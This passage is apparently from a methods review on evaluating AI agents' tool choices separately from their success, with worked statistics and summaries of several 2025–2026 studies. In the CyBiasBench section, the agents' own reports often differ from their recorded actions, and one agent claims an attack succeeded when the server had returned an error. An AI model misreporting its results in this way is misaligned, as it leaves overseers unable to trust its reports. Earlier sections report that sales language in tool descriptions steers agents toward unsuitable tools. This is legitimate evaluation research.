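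Whether two factors appear to interact can depend on whether their effects are measured in odds or percentage points. In the four-cell example, moving the spreadsheet to the top multiplies its odds by 2.33 when the prompt doesn't name it and by 2.28 when it does, but raises its share by 0.20 both times. That discrepancy is trivial, but it grows as shares approach 0 or 1. Multiplying the odds by 2.33 raises a share of 0.50 to 0.70, but it raises a share of 0.95 only to 0.98. An evaluator who finds an interaction in percentage points when shares are near 1 should check whether it also appears in the odds.

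*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that this formula literally describes how a model chooses when it answers with a single token, the unit of text that models produce. The model computes a score for every possible token, divides the scores by the temperature, and uses the formula to turn the results into probabilities. Doubling the temperature therefore halves every coefficient. A model with smaller coefficients may have weaker preferences or may just be running with more randomness, so it is safer to compare ratios of coefficients, such as how many extra steps would cancel out the effect of the praise.

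The model also assumes that adding or removing an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example, the agent picks scripts 2.72 times as often as the web form both before and after the praise. Buchanan and Foster tested this assumption with twelve language models that chose between investments with different expected returns and risks. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than another, or moving an investment to a different position, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, though the models' rankings were fairly stable. A fitted conditional logit may therefore show which features matter in the menus tested but, when a company adds another tool, mispredict how often the agent will pick each one.

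Conditional logit models only choices. To model success, the evaluator can fit an ordinary logistic regression to the assigned runs, using the same factors. A factor with a large coefficient for choice and a coefficient near zero for success affects what the agent picks but has little effect on whether it succeeds.

### Praise for tools that cannot do the job

Agents often find tools in registries, where each provider describes its own tool. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether sales language in those descriptions changes which tool an agent picks. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Each trial gave the model a request and two tool descriptions, and the model had to call one tool. Wang added praise such as "A world-class weather forecast tool" to one description, used neutral filler to keep the lengths similar, and ran every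 trial with the tools in both orders.

Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of the forecast, raised the share by 28 percentage points for nano and 40 for mini, about as much as a single superlative did.

The effect of praise depended on the tool's position, which these averages do not show. Using all four kinds of praise raised the share of trials in which Nano picked the tool from 76% to 94% when it came first, and from 29% to 98% when it came second. The 100% ceiling does not fully explain the larger gain in second place, because Wang estimates that praise multiplied the odds of being picked by about 5 in first place and 130 in second.

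Wang also varied both the praise a tool received and whether it could do the job. When the praised tool covered the wrong region or language, such as a US-only weather tool for a question about Nairobi, neither model ever picked it. But when the tool's numeric limit was too low for the task, praise raised nano's share of wrong picks from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%.

Another comparison varied whether descriptions stated these numerical limits in ordinary prose or in separate labelled fields. The table shows how often nano picked the tool that could do the job:

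| How the description states the limit | No praise | Praise on the unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| In prose | 84% | 49% |
| In separate fields | 88% | 75% |

Separate fields raised correct picks by only 4 points without praise but by 26 points with it, an interaction of about 22 points. Nano could compare the limits in prose well enough, and the fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of the praise. An evaluator who compared only praised prose with unpraised fields would have found a 38-point gain and might have credited all of it to the new format. Wang chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered results, which are themselves provisional until outside raters check the wording of the praise.

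The experiment fixed each tool's suitability by writing a limit into its description. It didn't run the tools or measure the models' success with an assigned tool. A wrong pick could therefore reflect either a preference for praised tools or trouble comparing the limits. When a task involved a 300 MB file and the tools' limits were 5 MB and 2 GB, nano picked the unsuitable tool in half the trials even without praise, which suggests it had trouble comparing them. Asking the model which tool could handle the file, without having it choose one, would test this directly.

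### Assuming that the tools are equal

Blankenstein and colleagues tried to remove differences in suitability. They put together ten groups of five similar tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests per group that every tool in the group should be able to handle. Seven models each chose a tool for every request. A model with no preference would pick each tool about 20% of the time. To reach equal shares, the models would have had to switch between 25% and 37% of their choices to other tools, on average.

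They then scrambled the tools' names, descriptions and lists of inputs, separately and in some combinations, for GPT-3.5 and a Gemini model. Changing descriptions usually moved choices more than changing names or inputs. But the effect varied between groups of tools, and could reverse the preferences in one group while barely affecting another. Because of this interaction with the type of task, the average effect is a poor guide to any particular tool.

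The design also leaves some interactions untested. Scrambling or keeping each of three features gives eight combinations, and the experiments covered six. For example, none scrambled both names and descriptions while leaving the inputs intact, so they can't show whether a familiar name makes up for a bad description.

The experiments assumed, without measuring it, that models could use the competing tools equally well, and one result suggests that this was sometimes wrong. Blankenstein and colleagues tested a remedy in which a smaller model first listed the suitable tools and the software then picked one at random. GPT-4.1 mini still underused one of the weather services, and the researchers suspect that it had trouble using that service even when no other was available. Measuring how often the model succeeds when assigned that service would settle whether it did.

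### Shopping when the obvious differences are gone

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models a choice of two products in a simulated online shop. The agent could look at both product pages before putting one item in its cart. The researchers tested every combination of 50 product pairs, ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", and three conditions: no message, the message on the first product, or the message on the second. Each model therefore had 1,500 configurations, and the full study included over 80,000 trials.

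They ran the experiment with ordinary pairs of products, with pairs that had the same customer rating, and with the same rating and the same price. The results for GPT-5 show how much each effect depended on the other differences between the products:

| Effect on the chance that GPT-5 picks a product | Ordinary pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being the cheaper of the two | +25 points | +76 points | −9 points, not significant |
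| Having the message | +13 points | +22 points | +53 points |

In the last column, "cheaper" means cheaper before the researchers changed the displayed prices. The cheaper product's advantage disappeared when they removed the price difference, so the model was responding to the price rather than to something else about cheap products. The messages had four times as much effect on pairs with equal ratings and prices as on ordinary pairs. Thirty people also chose between the products in the ordinary pairs, and the messages shifted their choices by about 10 points on average. Eight of the 17 models shifted by more than that, and nine by less.

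To equalise the ratings, Cherep and colleagues had to select different pairs of products, so this part of the comparison isn't cleanly factorial, and the rise from 25 to 76 points may partly reflect the new products. They equalised the prices by changing only what the page displayed for the same pairs, so the cause of the rise from 22 to 53 points is clearer.

These experiments held some features of the products equal and recorded what the agents put in the cart. They show that the strength of a preference depends on what else is on the page. Because there was no correct product, they did not measure the agents' ability and cannot show whether any of the choices made an agent less successful.

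### When the model changes together with its harness

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yu and Desell (2026) measured success and cost instead of preference. They tested two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.5, with three sets of tools: the usual full set, a command line without the file-editing tools, and a single tool for running code. They used two types of task, 93 computing problems and 100 requests to modify existing software. In this 3×2×2 design, each agent tried every task three times with each set of tools.

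Success rates differed by less than three points between sets of tools. The agents' choices among their usual tools therefore cost them very little success, but the cost of a run could change substantially. The table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two sets:

| Type of task | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing problems | 25% cheaper | 7% cheaper, not significant |
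| Modifying software | 14% more expensive, not significant | 20% cheaper |

A developer who tested only Codex on software changes would recommend the single tool, while one who tested only Claude Code on the same work might advise against it. But the 14% increase could be chance. It also came mostly from tasks where at least some runs failed, and it fell to 4% on tasks that the agent usually solved with every set of tools.

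The difference between the columns may not come from the models, because each model ran in a different harness. Yu and Desell suggest that Codex saved money because its code tool combined several searches in one call and returned less text. Those savings depend on how Codex handles tools, so GPT-5.5 might not achieve them in another harness. Compliance may also have differed, because the researchers could remove Claude Code's editing tool but could only instruct Codex not to use its own. The instruction mostly worked, since the logs they checked contained 344 uses of the tool in the unrestricted runs and 11 in the restricted ones.

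To separate the model from the harness, an evaluator has to run the same models in more than one harness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, did this with coding agents that control simulated robots. On 456 difficult tests in which the agent had to rely on the robot's sensors, the success rates were:

| Model | In Codex | In Claude Code | In Antigravity CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
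| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 22% | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29% | 25% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 25% | Not tested |

Moving from Codex to Claude Code lowered GPT-6 Astra's success rate by 12 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by only 1. GPT-6 Astra is clearly ahead when all three models run in Codex, but it scores lowest in Claude Code. Averaging each model's scores across the two harnesses gives 28%, 27% and 25.5%, which are too close to rank. GPT-6 Astra's 34% in Codex therefore reflects the harness as well as the model.

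The size of the interaction is uncertain. Each agent attempted each test once, so the 11-point difference between the two drops has a margin of error of roughly 8 points if the attempts are independent. When a model ran in another company's harness, its requests also passed through an adapter, which could have caused part of GPT-6 Astra's drop. A separate problem is that Google's Antigravity CLI ends the session whenever a content filter blocks one of Gemini's replies.

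The scores also don't show whether a harness changed the agent's choices or its skill. The agents could choose to move the robot step by step, write a program to control it, or train a control policy. GPT-6 Astra may have picked a worse approach in Claude Code, or carried out the same approach less well. Assigning the agent each approach in both harnesses would separate these two explanations.

Wang and colleagues also ran a 2×2 experiment on 391 of the tasks to test what GPT-6 Astra needed to succeed. Its success rate was 28% with only the ordinary sensors, 45% when it could look up the exact state of every object, 53% when it could reset the simulation and try again, and 68% with both. Exact information added 17 percentage points without resets and 15 with them, so the two effects were almost independent.

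A comparison of two versions of a robot soccer match was harder to interpret. Agents that had to rely on the robots' sensors won only in the version that provided a graphics processor, and only after training a control policy. But that version also included training software, faster copies of the match and an example of training in the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which of these made the difference. Testing the additions in different combinations would have shown this, but it would have required many more matches.

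### The cost of crossing everything

Each new factor with two levels doubles the number of cells. Five such factors make 32 cells, and testing one free and two assigned conditions in each makes 96 conditions. At 100 runs per condition, one agent needs 9,600 runs. Blankenstein and colleagues made about 500,000 calls to models and still describe their choices as limited by computing costs. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang could afford to run the praise experiment on eleven types of tool for nano but only three for mini.

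A fractional design saves money by running a chosen part of the cells. With three factors, an evaluator can run four of the eight cells and still estimate all three main effects:

| Cell | First in the list | Named in the prompt | Praised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each factor is on in two of the cells and off in the other two. Using fewer cells means that each main effect can't be separated from any interaction between the other two factors. Suppose praise does nothing, but position and naming interact as in the earlier example, where the share rose to 0.90 when the spreadsheet was both first and named. The four cells then have shares of 0.50, 0.34, 0.30 and 0.90. The praised cells average 0.60 and the others 0.42, so praise seems to add 18 points.

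Testing a larger fraction of the cells is safer. With five two-level factors, a well-chosen half of the 32 cells mixes each main effect only with an interaction among the other four factors, which is usually small. An evaluator can also test a fraction first to find which factors matter, then test every combination of those.

Blankenstein and colleagues similarly used only five of the 120 possible orders for their five tools. They moved the top tool to the bottom each time, so every tool appeared in every position once. But the same tools nearly always followed one another, so the design can't separate the effect of a tool's position from that of its neighbours. A check with random orders gave very similar results.

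More factors also mean more comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. An evaluator who tests 20 effects at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if none of the effects is real and the tests are independent. The Holm correction limits this risk by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and holding the smallest to the strictest threshold. With five tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. In the study of praise, two of the four kinds seemed to affect nano when Wang looked at them individually, but neither passed the correction. The evaluator should also decide before the runs which few comparisons matter most, and label any others as exploratory.

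The number of runs per cell depends on the smallest effect worth finding. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error. For shares near one half, a 2×2 design with n free runs in each cell can detect

- a main effect of about 1.4/√n
- an interaction of about 2.8/√n.

With 50 runs per cell, the evaluator can detect the 20-point effect of position in the first example. Detecting the 4-point effect of naming would take about 1,200 runs per cell. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size, so failing to find one in a small study does not show that the factors act independently. The same calculations apply to success in the assigned runs, where each option needs its own set of runs.

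These numbers hold only if every run is independent. At a temperature of zero, repeating the same prompt mostly produces the same choice, which is why Wang wrote 20 variants for each type of tool. At other temperatures, repeated runs of a task are still not independent, because a hard task tends to stay hard. Yu and Desell therefore averaged the three attempts at each task before comparing the sets of tools, so their sample size was the number of tasks. They also compared results on the same task under different sets of tools, which removed the differences in difficulty between tasks and let them detect several effects that noise would otherwise have hidden.

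## Reading choice and success together

The free runs give each option's share of the agent's choices, p_i, and the assigned runs give its success rate, q_i. The evaluator can plot each option as a point, with p_i on the horizontal axis and q_i on the vertical axis. A vertical line at 1/K, the share each of K options would get from an agent with no preference, separates neglected options from favoured ones. A horizontal line at the success rate the job requires separates good options from poor ones.

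With three options and a required success rate of 0.70, the options of agents A and B fall in these regions:

| | Neglected (share below 1/3) | Favoured (share above 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Good (0.70 or more) | A's formulas (0.1, 0.90) | None |
| Poor (below 0.70) | A's web form (0.1, 0.50), B's scripts and web form (both 0.1, 0.50) | A's scripts (0.8, 0.50), B's formulas (0.8, 0.55) |

Each region supports a different remedy:

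- **Favoured and good:** leave the agent alone, but check what it does when the option is unavailable.
- **Favoured and poor:** look for a good option that the agent neglects. Agent A has one, so its developer should redirect it. Agent B has none, so its developer has to improve its skill or repair the tool.
- **Neglected and good:** find out why the agent avoids the option, because ignorance and habit need different remedies.
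- **Neglected and poor:** do nothing, or remove the option from the tool list. Training is worthwhile only if some workplaces allow nothing else.

The horizontal line should not be the average of the agent's own success rates. Agent B's average is 0.52, which would put its formulas among the good options even though they fail in 45% of runs. The evaluator should also draw margins of error. With 50 assigned runs, a success rate near one half has a margin of about 14 percentage points either way, so an option measured at 0.62 may have a true success rate above the line.

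### How much the choices cost

The plot shows where the agent chooses badly, and choice loss measures how much success this costs. If q_ik is the success rate of option i on tasks of kind k, and P(k) is the share of tasks of that kind, then

choice loss = Σ P(k) max_i q_ik − S

The sum is the success the agent would achieve by taking its best option for every kind of task, and S is the success it achieved. When all tasks are alike, the sum is the success rate of the best option. Agent A's choice loss is 0.90 − 0.54 = 0.36, and agent B's is 0.55 − 0.54 = 0.01. An agent that fails with every option has a choice loss of zero, so a low choice loss does not show that an agent is good.

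Small samples make choice loss look too high, because the option that seems best may just have been lucky. If two options each succeed half the time and the evaluator tries each ten times, the higher of the two observed success rates will average about 0.59. An agent that could not have chosen better will then appear to lose 0.09. To avoid this, the evaluator can use half of the assigned runs to pick the best option for each kind of task, and the other half to measure that option's success rate.

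### Splitting the difference between two agents

Choice loss compares an agent with its own best choices. To compare two agents, an evaluator can borrow a method from demography, named after Evelyn Kitagawa. Demographers use it to split the difference between two countries' death rates into a part due to the ages of their populations and a part due to the death rates at each age. For two agents, the parts are choice and ability:

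S_A − S_B = Σ (p_A − p_B) × ½(s_A + s_B) + Σ (s_A − s_B) × ½(p_A + p_B)

For each option, the choice part multiplies the difference in the agents' shares by their average success rate, and the ability part multiplies the difference in their success rates by their average share. Each part is the sum of its products over all the options.

| Option | Choice part | Ability part |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.3500 | 0 |
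| Formula | −0.7 × 0.725 = −0.5075 | 0.35 × 0.45 = +0.1575 |
| Web form | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −0.1575 | +0.1575 |

Agent A's choices put it about 16 points behind agent B, and its greater skill with formulas puts it about 16 points ahead. Only the totals in the choice column have a clear meaning. The +0.35 for scripts, for example, does not show that scripts help agent A, because every extra script run is one fewer formula run.

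The size of each part depends on the weights. A's success would rise by 0.28 if it adopted B's choices, while B's would fall by only 0.035 if it adopted A's. The 0.1575 is the average of these two figures. Averaging treats the agents evenly, but it does not predict how much either agent's success would change if it switched. To estimate the effect of redirecting agent A, a developer needs A's own success rates.

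The calculation also assumes that the tasks are alike. If they differ, s_i reflects which tasks the agent picked for each option, and the "ability" part will include some skill at choosing.

### Matching options to tasks

The 100-task example shows this skill separately. The web form has a success rate of 0.60 on every task, while scripts average 0.60 but do better on the 50 suitable tasks (0.90) than on the others (0.30). The table shows what happens when an agent uses each for half the tasks but distributes them differently:

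| Use of scripts | Suitable tasks scripted | Other tasks scripted | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The agent in the example | 45 | 5 | 0.72 |
| Random | 25 | 25 | 0.60 |
| Worst possible | 0 | 50 | 0.45 |

The agent gains 0.12 over random use because it does 20 more of the suitable tasks with scripts and 20 more of the others with the form. Each of these 40 tasks has a success rate 0.30 higher than with the other option, which adds up to 12 extra successes. The evaluator can calculate the matching gain without knowing which tasks suit a script:

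matching gain = Σ p_i (s_i − q_i)

Here the formula gives 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.60) = 0.12 for scripts and zero for the form. It assumes that assigning an option doesn't change how well the agent uses it.

The remaining 0.03 is the agent's choice loss. The agent used the form for five tasks suited to scripts and used scripts for five that were not, and each of these ten mistakes lowered the expected number of successes by 0.30. Finding this loss requires separate success rates for the two kinds of task. Comparing the agent with the best single option would not reveal it, because the agent does better than either option alone.

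The correlation between choice share and success across options, a common shortcut, does not detect matching. In all four rows of the table, each option has a choice share of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.60. Since neither number varies, the correlation is undefined, whether the agent scores 0.75 or 0.45. Correlation also ignores the size of the differences. Agent B is mediocre at every option, but its correlation is 1 because it does slightly better on its favourite than on two equal alternatives.

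### Whether choice follows success

An agent may favour the best option because it works or because of a habit that happens to suit the current tools. The evaluator can tell these apart by changing which option works. But an agent that starts every run without memory can't know that the company has repaired the web form, so the evaluator has to make the change during a session or show the agent a record of recent results.

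*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) changed which tools worked during sessions of 90 requests to schedule meetings. The agents had three groups of tools for finding a free time, which differed only in their names and descriptions. Only one group worked at any moment, and calls to the others returned a failure with no explanation. Group X worked for the first 15 requests and group Y for the next 25. In some runs, group Z then replaced group Y without notice. In control runs, group Y kept working. Each model did 16 runs of each kind.

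Over the next 25 requests, the results were:

| Model | Calls to the working group: no change | After the change | Requests completed: no change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 40% | 94% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 23% | 80% | 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% | 17% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 25% | 98% | 87% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 sent similar shares of their calls to the working group of tools after the change, but GPT-5.5 completed more than twice as many requests. GPT-5.5 usually called the working tools along with others that failed, and Ye's test counts such a request as completed. Gemini called no tools from the working group in 57% of requests. An evaluator who looked only at the share of calls would have missed the difference in completed requests.

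DeepSeek often stayed with a group it had chosen early. In one run, it used group X from the start and kept calling the same two tools after they failed. It then took an afternoon time from another tool and drafted the email, although the user had asked for a morning meeting. It did this for all 25 requests. MiMo had a different problem, since it had settled on group Y before the change in only 2 of its 16 runs and so usually had no firm habit to change.

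Ye also added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored each agent by multiplying together the shares of its calls that went to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. These two agents could follow the working tools but did not do so consistently by default. The instruction hardly helped MiMo or Gemini, which may need training or a harness that switches tools for them.

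The instruction suits a test in which a tool either always works or always fails. With less predictable tools, an agent that followed it would abandon a tool after one bad result, even if that tool works 90% of the time. Ye suggests that future tests use tools that fail at random.

### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

The same questions arise when the options are whole plans rather than tools. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) gave agents data from equipment such as bearings, engines and batteries. Each agent had two hours to write a program that could predict faults, wear or remaining life for equipment it had not seen. The score is the percentage by which the program reduces a simple baseline's error.

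To separate design from execution, the researchers had a model summarise each agent's finished design in a few hundred words, without code. They then gave the summaries to other agents to carry out. The averages over 24 datasets were:

| Design | Carried out by GPT-6 Luna | Carried out by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Luna's | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| Astra's | 36.8 | 44.2 |

In this table, agents carrying out their own designs worked without a summary. Astra lost nearly all of its advantage when using Luna's designs. With the same averaging as in the Kitagawa split, design accounts for 9.25 points of the 13.2-point gap between the two agents, and execution accounts for 3.95.

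An agent's choice of design also depends on its capability. Astra had developed its designs by trying things on the data. When both agents planned without seeing any data, using one agent's plan rather than the other's made a difference of only about 1.5 points in the first set of runs. Astra's better choices therefore came largely from its ability to learn more from the data.

A good design for one agent may be a bad one for another. Qwen3.6, a model small enough to run on a workstation, delivered a working program in 57% of runs without a plan but in 32% with Astra's plans. An evaluator should therefore calculate choice loss from the agent's own success rates, not from those of a stronger agent.

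Chen and colleagues suggest a model in which the expected score from a design is

Φ((θ − c) / σ) × Q

where θ is the agent's ability, c is how demanding the design is, σ is the spread of both, and Q is what the finished design is worth. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between ability and demand into a probability of finishing. The agent does not know θ and chooses using an estimate, θ + δ, where δ is its error about its own strength.

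Suppose θ is 0 and σ is 1. A simple design has a demand of −1 and is worth 40 points, while an ambitious one has a demand of 1 and is worth 80. The agent would finish the simple design 84% of the time, for an average of 34 points, and the ambitious one 16% of the time, for an average of 13. If it overestimates its ability by 1.5, it expects an average of 40 points from the simple design and 55 from the ambitious one. It therefore picks the ambitious design and scores 21 points less on average, even though it has no particular preference for ambitious designs.

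This is a proposed explanation, since Chen and colleagues have not yet measured δ. An evaluator could look for such errors by asking the agent, in separate runs, how likely it is to succeed with each option and comparing the answers with q_i. Separate runs matter because Cheng and colleagues found that asking models about tools changed what they did next.

### When the choice is whom to ask

Some agents can also hand part of a task to another model, so they must decide whether to delegate and to whom. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured these decisions separately from success. Eleven models each did 425 tasks under five conditions, which differed in what information the models had about the other models. The table gives delegation and success rates for GAIA, the group of tasks where models delegated most. It also gives routing quality for all three groups of tasks combined.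 Routing quality is the share of delegations that went to the model with the best earlier record on the required skill.

| What the agent knew about the other models | Delegations per task | Routing quality | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.41 | 14.2% | 40.7% |
| Public claims about their strengths, in the prompt | 0.28 | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| Statistics from earlier tasks, in the prompt | 0.31 | 20.8% | 40.3% |
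| Summaries by other models, in the prompt | 0.29 | 15.5% | 39.3% |
| Statistics from earlier tasks, only on request | 0.19 | 29.5% | 40.8% |

Letting agents look up the statistics doubled their routing quality but barely changed their success, partly because they rarely delegated. Agents that could look up the statistics delegated less than half as often as those that knew only names, and better routing can't help on tasks where the agent does all the work itself. An evaluator who measured only success would have concluded that the information made no difference to the agents' behaviour.

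Gao and colleagues also estimate an attainable ceiling, the success rate the agents could have achieved by handing each whole task to the model with the best record. For GAIA the ceiling is 67.5%, which is 27 points above the agents' actual success rate with names only. The gaps for the other two groups of tasks are 15 and 31 points. Each gap resembles a choice loss, with the other models as the options.

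The ceiling is an estimate, because Gao and colleagues never ran the agents with these delegations assigned. It assumes that the other model gets all the context it needs and does as well as it did on earlier tasks. If the other models achieved only 70% of their earlier success rates, the gaps would shrink to 15, 6 and 19 points. The agents would still have room to improve, but a developer should first test whether assigning the delegations produces the gain.

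### When a worse option is a reasonable choice

Choice loss counts only success, so it can make a sensible choice look like a mistake. Suppose a script gets the totals right 80% of the time and costs $0.10 per run, while the web form gets them right 90% of the time and costs $0.70. The form costs $0.60 more per run and is right 10 percentage points more often, so each additional correct answer costs $6. If a correct answer is worth less than that to the company, the agent should use the script. The evaluator can account for cost by replacing each success rate q_i with q_i times the value of a success, minus the cost of a run.

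Failures also differ in how much harm they do. If a script fails in 10% of runs and each failure takes $5 of staff time to handle an error message, the average loss is $0.50 per run. If the web form fails in only 5% of runs but sometimes changes live records, at an average cost of $100 per failure, the average loss is $5 per run. An agent that uses the script instead of the form therefore succeeds less often but does less damage on average.

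An agent may also try an option that looks worse in order to explore, since it needs some runs to find out which option is best. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had models delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers over 50 rounds. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the model could see their records so far. Choi and colleagues measure bad choices by regret, which is the difference between the best available success rate and that of the chosen option, added up over all rounds. Compared with always using the better helper, using the weaker one for 15 rounds means 1.5 fewer correct answers on average, and using it for all 50 means 5 fewer.

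The models tested, including GPT-5, typically settled on one helper within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the weaker one. A standard algorithm that gives less-tested options a bonus explored more and usually ended up favouring the better helper. Some mistakes are unavoidable, because reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 tries of each helper, but a few rounds are far too little evidence for a permanent choice.

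Agents can also test too much. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory. Three used most of it to re-test candidates, while one trusted single readings too readily on an artificial set of candidates. On that set, every model's final pick was worse than a basic scripted strategy's. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, which suggests that some models re-tested because they had run out of new candidates to propose, not because they were deliberately seeking certainty.

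To judge whether exploration explains a choice, the evaluator should look at what the agent had seen before choosing. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) uses the exploitation rate, which is how often an agent picks the option with the best results so far. A low rate early in a session may reflect useful exploration, but if it stays low after many trials, the agent is probably not using what it has learned. Exploration cannot justify a poor choice if the agent keeps no record of its runs, because it cannot use what it finds in later runs.

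## A published study examined: attack choice and attack success in five agents

Security testers attack a system with its owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find, and AI agents can now do some of this work. In *CyBiasBench*, Lim and colleagues recorded which kinds of attack five agents attempted against practice websites and how often the attempts succeeded. They sorted the attempts into ten standard categories of web attack, called families. They concluded that each agent favours certain families, that this bias is separate from skill, and that agents resist steering that goes against it, which they call bias momentum. The study provides good evidence that the agents differ, but its evidence for bias momentum is weak because agents that don't resist at all could produce the same results.

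### The sessions

The agents were Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI, Kimi K2.5 in Kimi CLI and GLM-5.1 in OpenCode. They attacked three applications on isolated networks. Juice Shop is a practice shop with many kinds of deliberate weaknesses, MLflow 2.9.2 is an old version of real software with known flaws, and Vuln-Shop is a small shop built for this kind of test.

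In the free-choice sessions, the agents decided for themselves what to try. The four prompts formed a 2×2 design, varying whether the prompt listed the attack families and whether it told the agent to log every action or asked only for a summary table. Each of the five agents ran every prompt three times on each of three applications, which made 180 sessions, or 36 per agent. In another 450 sessions, Lim and colleagues asked each agent to concentrate on one attack family per session, covering all ten families on all three applications, again with three repeats.

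A program applied fixed rules to the recorded web traffic, leaving out ordinary page loads and sorting the other requests into attack families. A second set of rules checked for signs of success, such as a server response showing that the attack had worked or a change in who was logged in. The study used the recorded traffic rather than the agents' own reports because the reports often differed from what the agents had done. In one case, an agent claimed a success when the server had returned an error.

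Three security experts also labelled 500 of the requests. Their average agreement with one another on the families was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The families are therefore clear enough for experts to recognise. The figure doesn't measure how often the program agreed with the experts, and it doesn't cover the success checks.

A bigger difficulty is that the study counts each attack request as an attempt. The agents could use automated scanners, which can send many requests from one command. Suppose an agent gives ten commands, one for each family. Nine send one request each, and the tenth starts a scanner that sends 91. The agent has treated the families equally, but 91% of its logged attempts are in one family. The study's choice shares therefore measure where the agent's traffic went. To measure what the agent decided to try, an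 evaluator would also count commands, or the first family it tried in each session.

### How the agents differed

| Agent | Entropy, bits | Families tried per session | Largest family's share of a session | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.607 | 7.8 | 32% | 32.4% |
| Kimi | 2.376 | 7.2 | 35% | 25.7% |
| GLM | 2.202 | 7.7 | 45% | 30.2% |
| Codex | 1.652 | 4.1 | 51% | 21.3% |
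| Gemini | 1.122 | 3.1 | 67% | 31.7% |

These are averages over each agent's free sessions. An even spread over ten families would have an entropy of 3.32 bits. Claude and Gemini had almost the same success rate, although Claude typically tried more than twice as many families.

Gemini must have concentrated on different families in different sessions, so its low entropy doesn't show a preference for any particular family. Two-thirds of its attempts in a typical session went to one family, but its most-used family over all 36 sessions received only 22.7% of its attempts. With no family above that share, the entropy of its pooled attempts must be at least 2.26 bits, twice its average within a session.

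Persistence may explain part of this. Gemini moved to another family after 42% of failed attempts, compared with 60% of successful ones. After 34% of failures, it tried the same family again on the same part of the site. Claude, Codex and Kimi changed families about equally often after failures and successes. An agent that keeps trying where it fails will have low entropy even if it starts with no favourite.

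Lim and colleagues also report how much of the variation between sessions is associated with the agent's identity. The effect size is 0.43 for entropy and 0.05 for success, where 1 means that the agent accounts for all of the variation in the ranked results. They take this as evidence that choice distinguishes the agents better than success does.

That is true of these sessions, but an effect size of 0.05 doesn't mean that the agents were equally successful. Claude's success rate was about 1.5 times Codex's. Working back from the published formula gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the differences in success between the agents, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. The applications may also differ so much in difficulty that they account for most of the variation, which would make the agents' share look small. Calculating the effect size separately for each application would remove that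 problem.

### Whether the habits are stable

The best evidence that the agents differ in what they choose comes from a shuffling test. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between two agents' choice distributions was 0.0543 out of a possible 1. Lim and colleagues then shuffled the agents' names 5,000 times among sessions with the same application and prompt. The shuffled groups differed by 0.015 on average and never by more than 0.038, so the observed difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

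To show that the habits do not depend on the prompt, the study compares the figure of 0.0543 between agents with a figure of 0.0379 for the same agent under different prompts. These figures are not directly comparable. By the study's definition, the prompt figure measures how far each group of prompts lies from the agent's own average, while the agent figure measures how far one agent lies from another. Points are closer to their centre than to each other, so a figure measured from the average will usually be smaller.

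In an appendix, the average distance from the centre for the four separate prompts is given as 0.0258. Small divergences behave like squared distances, so with four prompts the average divergence between two prompts is about 8/3 as large, or 0.07. That is more than the difference between agents. But each agent has only 9 sessions per prompt, out of 36 in total, and smaller groups differ more by chance. If groups of 36 sessions differ by 0.015 when shuffled, groups of 9 should differ by about 0.06. On this rough estimate, most of the difference between prompts could be noise. Lim and colleagues are probably right that these four prompts changed the agents' choices little, but their comparison does not establish it.

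Attack choice depended far more on the application than on the agent. The same agent's choices differed by an average of 0.217 between applications, four times the overall difference between agents. On Juice Shop all five agents chose much the same mix of attacks, with an average divergence of 0.038, compared with 0.144 on Vuln-Shop. Lim and colleagues accept that different applications expose different weaknesses, and limit their claim to differences between agents on the same application. A buyer therefore can't assume that an agent will favour the same attack family on a new website.

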